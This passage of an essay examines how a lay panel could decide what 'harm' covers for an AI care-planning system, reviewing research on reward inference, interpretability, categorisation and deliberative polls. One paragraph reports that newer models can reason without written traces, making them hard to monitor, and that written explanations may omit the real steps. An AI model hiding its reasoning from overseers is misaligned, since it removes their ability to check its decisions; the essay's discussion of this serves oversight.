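The person rates using the same weights, but applies them to the strengths they believe are there. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators were right to value grasping, but they sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they mistakenly believed it had grasped it.

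Developers want to work backwards from ratings to weights. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The developers know how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she perceives in each story, so they have four equations with four unknown weights. Solving them gives weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for scariness, which she likes, and −1 for moral instruction and −2 for rule-breaking, which she dislikes.

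The method fails if a feature never affects the ratings. In another example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. The ratings are then consistent with any weight for security flaws, including a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to produce flaws. If the evaluator also rates a fifth block and notices a security flaw in it, the developers can work out the weight, provided they know what the evaluator believed about each block. This works even though the evaluator still misjudges the earlier block.

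The care company could make the same mistake. Suppose every forecast the panel reads mentions ready-made meals but leaves members to infer that the resident will forget how to cook. If no member infers this, the developers can't learn from the votes how much members care about losing the ability. The company should include at least one forecast that spells out the loss. It could also ask members, before they vote, to write down what they think will happen to the resident, so that the developers can tell a member who doesn't mind the loss from one who missed it.

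The problem is worse if the evaluator lacks the feature altogether. In Lang and Forré's model, value is a sum over the person's own features. Two plans that differ only in something outside that set therefore have the same value, and a system that maximises the sum can change that thing by any amount without lowering the sum. Suppose one of the care system's variables measures how far a plan has shaped what a resident wants. If the panel has no such feature, the formula treats its members as indifferent to it, when they may never have thought about it. More ratings of the same kind won't help. Someone has to introduce the feature to the panel first and then ask how much it matters.

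Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They suggest taking a much larger set of features from inside an AI model, in the hope that each human feature is a weighted sum of some of them. This might help developers interpret a panel's votes, but it would not explain any of the extra features to the panel.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

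The best evidence that people can learn a machine's categories comes from chess. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They represented each concept as a vector, a direction in the program's internal activity, and used a mathematical search to find it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), a later version of the study, describes this search as convex optimisation.

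The researchers taught the concepts through examples instead of explaining them in words. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in all, and the researchers compared scores before and after the teaching. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

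All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 47%, although at least one concept was not conveyed successfully. The numbers are also small. The percentages would fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

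Still, the first player's rise from 0% to 42% is hard to explain by luck. It suggests that a person can learn a pattern from a machine even if nobody has a name for it.

It says much less about lay people. Grandmasters have spent most of their lives looking at chess positions, so they can relate a new pattern to thousands they already know. If an example shows AlphaZero giving up a piece for no obvious reason, a grandmaster can work out the next several moves and see what the sacrifice gained. A retired bus driver looking at a table of sleep and grip measurements has no similar knowledge to draw on, though an experienced care worker might.

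Panel members have an easier job in one respect, because they only have to recognise the category well enough to say whether it matters, not act on it under pressure. The company could borrow the teaching method, for example by showing the panel 20 forecasts in which a nameless variable is high and 20 in which it is low, then asking members to sort some new ones. If they can't, they have not learned the category and shouldn't vote on it.

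If panel members can sort the new forecasts, they have learned to imitate the system. That is a good goal in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than human players. In the care case, it only shows that members recognise the variable. A member might sort every forecast correctly without knowing why the pattern should matter to a resident.

### What a language model can put into words

If the care system contains a language model, the obvious shortcut is to ask it what its categories mean. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied which of a model's internal representations it can report. They used the company's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

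For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that makes it more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Applying this method to the model's activity at a given moment gives a short list of words the model is disposed to produce. When the researchers told the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

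They also tested how much of a concept the model can report. They recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about lightning", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they split the result into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. But swapping the word part of one concept for that of another put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

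The result shows that most of what the model represents about a concept has little influence on what it reports about that concept. It does not show that the model can explain only 6–7% of what it has learned about lightning, because variance measures the size of a signal, and a small signal can carry the important information.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on briefings, they gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to continue the text. It continued in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the words it was disposed to say. When they asked it when the events took place, "past" did appear. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, these reportable representations play no part in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. A care system could likewise use a category in every forecast and leave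 it out of its explanations unless someone knew to ask about it.

The method also misses the categories a panel most needs help with. It starts from the vocabulary, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases, but a category that no phrase fits would still be missing from the list, and the list would not show that anything was missing.

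Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to Levine, this is often the only way even engineers can understand what a model is thinking, and current safety practice depends heavily on it. Levine adds that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes them very difficult to monitor. Such a model's written explanation may read well but omit the steps that produced the forecast.

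### What a briefing can claim

A panel can judge many forecasts without the new variables. Anyone told what will happen to the woman who used to cook, or to the man who comes to like company, can understand their cases. A briefing can describe such events in ordinary words, and a care specialist can check whether the description is realistic. It is harder when the system treats two forecasts differently and nobody can see any difference between the two people.

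The company then has to describe the variable itself, and that description can be tested. Suppose the engineers describe a variable as "loss of everyday skills". They could give people outside the project this phrase and some new forecasts, and ask them to guess whether the variable is high or low in each forecast. If the guesses are no better than chance, the description is wrong, or at least useless to a panel.

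A good overall score isn't enough either. All three candidate readings of "harm" agree on 890 of the 1,000 forecasts. Suppose people who use the description guess right on all of those and do no better than a coin toss on the 110 disputed ones. They would still be right about 945 times in 1,000. The company could truthfully report 94.5% accuracy to the panel, even though the description fails on the forecasts the panel needs it for. The briefing should therefore give the score for the disputed forecasts separately.

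Engineers can also change the variable inside the model, much as Gurnee and colleagues swapped soccer for rugby, to see how the forecasts change. If raising "loss of everyday skills" mainly changes the predicted number of falls and doesn't affect predictions about cooking and dressing, the variable probably measures something closer to balance. The guessing test can miss this kind of mistake because frail people tend both to lose skills and to fall, so the two may appear together in the records.

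The engineers shouldn't write the descriptions alone. They know how the model behaves, but a care specialist is more likely to notice that the residents in a strange cluster have all recently lost a husband or wife. The company also shouldn't rely on a single team, which may prefer the reading that flags the fewest plans. Panel members can't detect a slanted or mistaken description through discussion alone, because they can't look inside the model. A second team could describe the same variables without seeing the first team's text, and the panel could then question both teams about any variable they disagree on.

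Some variables will probably be impossible to describe. The briefing should then state this, along with how many of the disputed forecasts depend on them. Members can still decide how cautious the system should be when it relies on something nobody can explain. But that would be a decision about the risk of the unknown, and the company should not present it as a decision about what "harm" covers.

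Later events will expose some of the remaining errors. If a description links a variable to broken bones and no fractures follow, somebody will notice. But suppose the briefing describes a variable as "contentment" when it tracks sedation. Residents with high scores are quiet, sleep well and make no complaints, as the description would suggest. Outsiders who guess from the same records would probably pass the description, and so might a second team. To find the mistake, someone would have to visit those residents and check their medication.

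## Experiments on how people apply words to unfamiliar things

People who have an accurate description of a new variable still have to decide whether an old word applies to what the variable tracks. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars have studied how people make such decisions in simpler cases, such as a salmon with few salmon genes, or a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. The participants answered on their own, with no experts to question and nobody to argue with, so they resemble panel members before deliberation begins. Most of the results are relevant to the meaning question, because they concern what a word already covers. None of the experiments on word use asked about "harm".

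### Following the biologists, or the shoppers

If Putnam was right that speakers defer to experts about what a word like "gold" applies to, people should reclassify a thing when the relevant scientists disagree with them. *Deference in Categorisation* (Braisby, 2001) tested this on psychology students at the Open University in Britain. The first experiment had 68 students and involved no experts. Each student imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon and a chicken, and then learning from the packaging that someone had altered them. In every case, the food looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal.

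When the packaging mentioned only genetic modification, people answered 96% of the time that the salmon was still a salmon, the apple still an apple, and so on. The figure fell to about 55% when half of the genes came from other species, and to about 42% when nearly all of them did. Braisby notes that the story may have raised these figures because it began by calling the food a salmon.

Another 90 students read similar stories with an extra sentence in which most biologists said the food was, or was not, a salmon. A further 62 students read the opinion of most shoppers instead. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the shop's name for the food.

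| What the packaging revealed | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic modification, no details | 88% | 24% | 86% | 64% |
| Half the genes from the same broad group (for salmon, other fish) | 86% | 23% | 71% | 45% |
| Half the genes from outside that group | 63% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

Biologists reversed the majority's classification in the first row, where the share of answers accepting the modified food fell from 96% with no expert in the story to 24% with biologists against it. Biologists also had more influence than shoppers in every row. But shoppers, who have no special knowledge of genes, still moved the answers by 23 percentage points in the first row and 26 in the second, so some of the biologists' influence is probably ordinary conformity. The design may have added to it, because each student saw every food twice,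 once with each verdict, and could easily guess that the experimenter expected the verdict to matter.

When the biologists said no, about a quarter of answers went against them. One student wrote, "The apple we eat is not defined by biologists". Such answers needn't be mistaken, because "apple" is a word in cooking as well as in botany, and someone who wants to bake a pie has little reason to care about the genes.

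In *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, Braisby (2003) repeated the experiment with water, salt, soap and vitamin C. In these stories the manufacturer had changed each substance so thoroughly that it needed a new chemical formula. Sixty students accepted an average of 3.0 of the four substances when chemists did, and 0.4 when chemists didn't. Another 60 students, who heard from shoppers instead, accepted an average of 1.9 when the shoppers did and 1.1 when they didn't.

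Braisby also looked at individuals' answers, since averages can hide differences between people. Half of one group of students always sided with the chemists, whatever the chemists had decided, and 15% of the other group always sided with the shoppers. If 15% of people would follow anyone, only about 35% followed the chemists because of what chemists know.

Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, returned to the modified foods with 40 people, half students and half working people from one neighbourhood. In all eight stories, 21 followed the biologists and 14 stuck to their own answers, while the other 5 did some of each. Everyone also took a test of finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Among those who did worse on the test, 89% always followed the biologists, compared with 23% of those who did better. The gap is large, though each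 group had only about 20 people. Braisby and Hanlon suggest that people who rely on their surroundings when they look at a drawing also rely on other people when they classify things.

In a panel of 25 with the same mix, about 13 members, a majority, would adopt an expert's classification as soon as they heard it. An engineer could decide the vote without giving any reasons, just by remarking in passing that one of the care system's variables "isn't really harm".

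But people may be less willing to defer to experts about harm than about salmon. Braisby describes an earlier experiment in which Malt asked people what they would do about an object halfway between two categories. For natural things, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, 75% chose to ask an expert. For manufactured things, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% said you could call it whichever you want. Harm doesn't clearly fit with either the natural or the manufactured things. Panel members might want a doctor to decide whether a painless lump counts as harm, but not want anyone to decide that about the man who came to like company.

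### Water in one sense and not in another

Braisby's students had to answer yes or no, but Tobia, Newman and Knobe offered a third option in *Water is and is not H2O*. Their online participants read Putnam's story about the liquid with a different chemical formula, or a matching story about gold or tigers. Those who read about the liquid could say that it was water, that it wasn't, or that it was water in one sense but not in another, if you think about what it really means to be water.

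Six hundred people took part, and 391 passed a reading check. Those whose story described a perfect lookalike answered as follows.

| Lookalike | It is | It is not | It is in one sense and is not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Putnam held that the liquid is simply not water, but only a quarter of participants agreed. When the liquid, metal or animal had neither the right composition nor the right appearance, between 69% and 81% said that it simply wasn't water, gold or a tiger. Appearance therefore seems to matter in itself, and not only as a clue to what a thing is made of.

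The third option may have attracted some people because it sounds the most thoughtful. When Tobia and colleagues asked 182 others to rate its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings for the lookalikes were 4.7 for "in a sense it is" and 4.4 for "in a sense it isn't", both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues also suggest that people may have been describing a borderline case. Someone might say that a man of five feet eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, although only one kind of tallness is involved. They propose testing this with a clear borderline case but did not do so.

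The difference would matter to the developers of the care system. If losing the ability to cook is a borderline harm, the system could give it a number between no harm and serious harm. If it is a harm in one sense but not in another, a number in the middle would misrepresent both senses, and somebody would have to choose which sense the system should act on. That choice would be a revision question, which no survey of existing usage could answer.

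Tobia and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with words that are closer to value terms than "water" and "gold" are. In one, a woman looks after her children only because she wants others to see her as caring. People agreed that she was clearly a mother in one sense, and also that ultimately she was not a mother at all. "Harm" could easily work the same way. A panel member might think that the man who now enjoys company is no worse off in the everyday sense, and also that something bad happened to him when a plan changed what he wanted. A yes-or-no ballot would not distinguish this member from someone who saw nothing wrong.

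The purpose of a classification also affected people's answers. Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people one lookalike story each, and told some of them about a rule that used the word "water". In one version, a university must give students water for a science test. In the other, town residents may not create home pools of water without approval. People were more inclined to count the lookalike as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain.

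Tobia and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, a genetically modified fish that nobody could distinguish from a salmon without a laboratory. They asked 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish a salmon when it was for sale at a farmers' market than when scientists wanted it for testing. The graduate students spent longer on the questions but gave similar answers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the effect.

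The care company therefore couldn't ask people what "harm" covers and expect one answer for every use. The same residents might count the loss of cooking skills as harm when asked which plan to choose, but not when asked whom to compensate. If the company doesn't state the purpose, members will probably assume one, and their assumptions may differ.

The facts a story leaves out can matter as much as its purpose. Braisby and Hanlon describe a well-known experiment by Rips in which participants judged that a bird-like animal was still a bird after radiation made it look like an insect. When Hampton, Estes and Simmons re-examined the experiment, only a minority of people judged this way. Most of their participants went by appearance and behaviour when the story didn't mention the animal's offspring. A briefing that leaves out one fact about a resident could shift a panel's judgment in the same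 way.

### Judges, dictionaries and word counts

The developers could try to avoid these complications by looking up "harm" in a dictionary or searching a large collection of texts to see how people use the word. American judges do both to find the ordinary meaning of a word in a law. Lee and Mouritsen (2021) recall in *The Corpus and the Critics* that they first proposed text searches a decade earlier because they saw shortcomings in dictionaries and judges' intuitions.

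An experiment compared these methods using the word "vehicle". The participants were 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 people from an online survey site. One group said whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. For the others, the invented word "ailac" replaced "vehicle" so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew about vehicles. They were given either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or the results of a text search, which listed words that often appear near it, such as "electric" and "motor", with some sample sentences.

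Judges and lay people who relied on their own understanding gave very similar answers. They agreed on whether buses and crutches are vehicles, but all the groups, including the judges, split roughly evenly on canoes. There may be no clear fact about whether "vehicle", as people use it now, covers canoes, and the same could be true of whether "harm" covers some of the 110 disputed forecasts.

The two substitutes did much worse. Every judge who relied on ordinary understanding called a bus a vehicle, but only 68% of judges with the search results called it an ailac. For aeroplanes, about 81% of judges with the search results went against the majority view. The dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", led judges to include too much. About 32% of judges who used it counted crutches, compared with 8% of those who relied on ordinary understanding.

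Measured against the majority's ordinary judgment, judges using either substitute were wrong about 30% of the time. A larger experiment, with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "labor", found error rates of about 42% for search results and 35% for dictionary definitions. Real judges would probably make fewer errors, because they know what a vehicle is as well as what the dictionary says. A developer who turns a definition into a software rule is in a worse position, because the rule contains only the definition.

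Another group of 82 people rated how typical a vehicle each of ten things was, and judged whether it was technically a vehicle. The answers people gave from search results correlated closely with the typicality ratings (0.93). People mostly write about cars when they use the word "vehicle", so a search finds cars. A search for "harm" in care records would similarly find falls and bedsores. It would probably find little that bears on the woman who stopped cooking, even if every family in the country would call her loss a harm when asked.

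Asking people is therefore the better way to answer the meaning question, at least for a word they know well. But these experiments used ordinary judgments as the standard for counting errors, so the results can't show that those judgments are correct in any further sense. People could all use "harm" in a way that ignores something they would care about if they noticed it.

### When a word appears in a rule

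People may read a word differently when they find it in a rule. Many American judges presume that words in statutes have their ordinary meanings, partly because they think ordinary people read them that way. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested this assumption in five studies with 4,365 participants in all, and found that people regularly take phrases in law to have technical legal meanings.

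Participants also thought that legal experts know more about what such terms mean, and deferred to them. Participants' answers depended both on whether a term appeared in a law and on what kind of term it was. Tobia and colleagues mention "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal" as terms that could have either an ordinary or a legal meaning. Experts sometimes disagree about which kind of term a word is. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the majority of the Supreme Court treated "access" to a computer as a technical term, while three dissenting justices preferred the ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result.

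The care company's promise to avoid plans that lead to "harm" is also a rule, and it looks like one. The daughter of the woman who used to cook might read it and assume that lawyers have already defined the word. A panel member who assumes this may try to guess the official definition, or wait for an expert to supply it, instead of saying what seems harmful. To learn what people ordinarily mean by "harm", the company would do better to describe a resident's life and ask about that, without mentioning the rule. To have a panel decide what the rule should cover, the company has to mention the rule, and should tell members that no definition exists yet.

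### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers, unlike judges and biologists, have particular training in moral questions. If that training makes their verdicts on unfamiliar cases steadier, that would be some reason to give them a larger part in the revision and weight questions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by giving moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. Some of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one, either by pushing a man into the trolley's path or by switching the trolley to another track. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.

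Later work by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann is slightly more favorable to the experts. They compared ethicists with lay people on five known biases and found that ethicists had a small advantage on some but were still subject to others.

An order effect matters most when people are unsure, as they probably would be about the 110 disputed forecasts. A panel may judge the case of the man who came to like company more harshly if it first reads about a resident whom a plan sedated than if it first reads about the woman and her ready-made meals. The company could easily check this by giving half the members the forecasts in reverse order and comparing their first votes. If the two halves disagree about the man, their votes partly reflect the order in which they read the forecasts. Replacing the members with philosophers probably wouldn't remove the problem.

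## What deliberation experiments show about informed judgment

Members of a lay panel deliberate before they answer, unlike the people in those experiments. Political scientists have studied such panels for decades by surveying members before and after they deliberate. Most of the panels dealt with public policy, where people already knew the relevant words and argued about what to do. The results are therefore more relevant to the revision and weight questions than to whether people can learn an unfamiliar category.

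### How a Deliberative Poll works

The best-known design is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of a population, then give participants a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal, usually after outsiders have checked it for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions, and put them to a panel of experts who hold different views. They don't have to reach agreement on the proposals, and at the end they answer the survey again.

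A control group answers the same two surveys without taking part, because opinions can also shift for other reasons, such as the news. Suppose that support for the middle reading of "harm" rises from 40% to 58% among participants and from 41% to 45% in the control group. The poll's effect is 14 points (18 − 4). But the control group had no briefing, experts or discussion, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

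In 2019, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to consider 47 proposals. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses the results on five major issues, including immigration and health care. On 26 of the proposals, large numbers of Democrats or Republicans began with the most extreme views. Deliberation significantly reduced the polarisation on 20 of these, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. Positive feelings towards the other party also rose, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to NORC's *America in One Room*.

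Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that about a year after deliberating, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote. Participants' shift toward more moderate policy opinions seems to have been less durable. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, describes the moderation as only short-term and includes a question for students about why people went back to their old views. How long opinions last matters if the care company wants to treat a panel's verdict as its members' settled opinion.

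A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Democrats and Republicans may have moved closer because they learned something, or because spending a pleasant weekend together made it harder to hold extreme views of each other. A panel on "harm" would have few party loyalties to soften.

Gains in knowledge are easier to interpret. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* relied on the random selection of members for Lisbon's citizens' assembly. Two full-day sessions increased members' political knowledge and their sense that the political system responds to people like them.

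*A meta-analysis of the effects of democratic innovations on citizens*, by Theuwis, Jacobs and van Ham, combines the results of 100 quantitative studies published between 1980 and 2020. It examines effects on participants' attitudes, behaviour and capabilities, partly because it was unclear which effects hold up from one study to the next. These outcomes matter to anyone who hopes that panels will strengthen democracy, but a person could become better informed and more confident about politics without getting any better at deciding whether an existing word applies to a new case.

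### Deliberative Polls about AI

Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has recently used the method on AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which the lab held in October 2025, involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions rather than systems that generate text or images. The topics included healthcare, housing, work and developers' legal responsibilities. The care-planning system would raise many of the same issues.

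The Colorado groups were small. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 18 percentage points between random groups of 52 and 67 people. For the two national groups, the figure is about 9 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation reduces the effect of chance, but a company that wanted to detect a 5-point shift would still need many more people.

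In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from India and the United States, and the partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of them also answered participants' questions as experts, so they might have overlooked the same things in their answers as in the briefing.

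Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them directly rather than guessing from their location or language. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also worked with Meta on *AI Wearables*, a pair of polls about wearable devices with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India.

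These are sensible opinions about what an agent may do, and people could form them with the words they already had. A panel on the meaning of "consent" would also have to decide, for instance, whether approval counts as consent if an assistant won it by building rapport, as in Spizzirri's example.

### Whether a group's conclusions fit its reasons

Researchers can check whether people's conclusions fit their reasons even when there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) did this for 19 forums using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI).

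One of the forums was a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, about a road through the Daintree rainforest. Each juror sorted statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". One statement was that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the road mattered most for tourism. Jurors also ranked five options, from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. For every pair of jurors, the researchers calculated one correlation between their sortings of the statements and another between their rankings of the options. Each correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

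The index depends on the gap between the two correlations. In the notation of Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, C stands for a person's answers on the statements (the considerations), P for the ranking of options (the preferences), and ρ for a correlation:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)| over all pairs of people i and j

Suppose two jurors both worry about the reef and sort the statements alike (0.8), but their rankings of the options are almost unrelated (0.1). The gap is 0.7, so this pair alone would score −0.4. Two other jurors disagree about the statements (−0.6) and about the options (−0.5). Their gap is only 0.1, so they would score 0.8. The second pair will vote against each other, but they disagree about the road about as much as they disagree about the statements. A group can therefore score well without reaching consensus. People who answered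 at random would score about 0.

Before deliberation the 12 jurors scored −0.07, close to random, and afterwards they scored 0.49. The average gap in the formula fell from about 0.54 to about 0.26. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low initial score to misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners, which had divided people who agreed about much of what mattered.

The table shows this jury and some of the other groups. A biobank is a store of human tissue or other samples for research.

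| Group | DRI before | DRI after |
|---|---|---|
| Daintree road, jury | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, organisers explained the rules of discussion | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, members worked out their own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control group | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Genome editing, jury | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, control group | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Western Australian biobank, lay citizens | 0.21 | 0.50 |
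| Western Australian biobank, stakeholders | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and in 11 of them the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. Across all the forums, taking part raised an individual's score by about 0.11 on average. Lay citizens gained more than stakeholders in the two cases where Niemeyer and colleagues could compare them, though they call this finding very provisional. If it is right, it is a reason not to replace a lay panel with representatives of care providers and patients' groups, who may arrive with positions to defend.

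The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 participants, and those who completed all the surveys may have been the most engaged. Few of the forums had a control group.

The most important design feature was what Niemeyer and colleagues call group building, preparing members to work together before they discuss the issue. They rated it from 1 (almost none) to 5, and each additional point was associated with a gain of nearly 0.08. It helped most with complex issues. The forum with the lowest rating fell from 0.14 to 0.02. These are mostly comparisons between forums on different subjects, so something else may explain part of the pattern. Still, the care company could, with little effort, let members write their own rules of discussion on the first morning. Longer forums did not score better, although the researchers had expected them to.

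Giving a panel more power did not reliably help either. On highly complex issues, forums with a direct influence on policy tended to improve less, perhaps because members began bargaining for the outcomes they preferred. At one forum on climate change, some committed sceptics left once they realised they would not prevail, and the remaining group then scored higher. The index can therefore rise because dissenters leave, which seriously limits its use as a measure of a panel's quality. If the members who most value independence left the panel on "harm", the rest might well agree more consistently, but the company would have lost the people most likely to object to the man's group activities.

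A panel can get a high score without understanding the facts. If the briefing wrongly described sedation as "contentment", members who value contentment would prefer the plans said to increase it, and those who value activity would oppose them. The panel could then score very well even though every member was wrong about what the plans do.

### The influence of experts and briefings

Something other than reasoning together, such as conformity, might raise the index. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that the index would fall if people copied one another's conclusions without sharing the reasons. Copying both conclusions and reasons would raise it, but scores also improved among pairs who continued to disagree about both. Members also gave their answers in private, so they gained nothing by pretending to agree.

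Experts' influence is harder to rule out. If members adopted an expert's whole way of looking at an issue, their reasons and conclusions would fit together, and the score would rise. Niemeyer and colleagues think this unlikely when experts present competing views, and they found no sign in their data that experts' framing drove the changes. They cite Druckman, who concluded in 2004 that competing frames and discussion among people with different opinions can overcome the effect of an issue's wording, and Westwood, who found in 2015 that the most effective persuasion in deliberating groups comes from other members.

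This looks inconsistent with Braisby and Hanlon's experiment, in which about half of the participants always followed the biologists. The results probably differ because the biologists in those stories were in near agreement and nobody contradicted them. A panel on immigration can hear from economists who disagree, but the care company's own engineers may be the only people who understand its new variables. The protection that Niemeyer and colleagues describe would then be missing, unless a second team had examined the model independently.

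It is also unclear how much discussion adds to reading. Niemeyer and colleagues say that information alone can improve the index, that its effect is hard to isolate, and that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect. Niemeyer goes further in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University (ANU), saying that results from the index challenge the assumed "primacy of deliberative exchange".

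If most of the gain comes from good material and time to think, the company could send the briefing to 1,000 people at home for the price of a panel of 25. It would also avoid the risk that one confident speaker misleads the room. But it would lose contributions like those of the bus driver and the woman who had looked after her mother, which a briefing could include only if the company already knew that such cases mattered.

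### AI agents in place of panel members

Panel members would soon be exhausted if they had to meet every time the company replaced its world model. One proposal is to let AI agents deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago with 746 people. Each person took part in three procedures for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without discussion.

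Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The 1.5-point difference is statistically significant but small. Part of both figures may be noise, because people seldom divide a budget exactly the same way twice. Even when participants took part directly, they talked to machines, so the experiment does not show what people would have learned from one another. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system.

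An agent can also report only what the person thought during the interview. If another member points out that people sometimes welcome a loss just to save others trouble, the agent can't tell whether this would have persuaded the person. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which matters most for reinterpretation questions, because few people have an opinion on them before they learn about the cases.

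The agents also had unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions between agents with invented clients, an agent influenced the outcome more if its client told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Its influence also depended on the underlying language model. A resident with a less cooperative agent would therefore have more say over what "harm" covers.

In an earlier stage of the project, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents with invented clients drafted policies in ordinary language. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, and the clients were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forces people to disagree. Agents discussing "harm" might likewise settle at once for a vague formula such as "serious" loss of capacity.

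Flechtner's results are more discouraging. He reviewed 1,980 discussions, each between five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their positions equally well, but their DRI scores rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. Before deliberating, the agents held opinions only about a third as varied as those in human assemblies. Their opinions then moved further apart during deliberation, while those of human members usually move closer together. Telling agents to play different characters did not reproduce the human pattern. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but that nobody should yet treat them as deliberators in their own right.

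Some systems leave the opinions to people and use AI only to look for common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called the Habermas Machine. Group members write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The members criticise the winning statement, and the process repeats. In experiments, people endorsed the resulting statements more than statements written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

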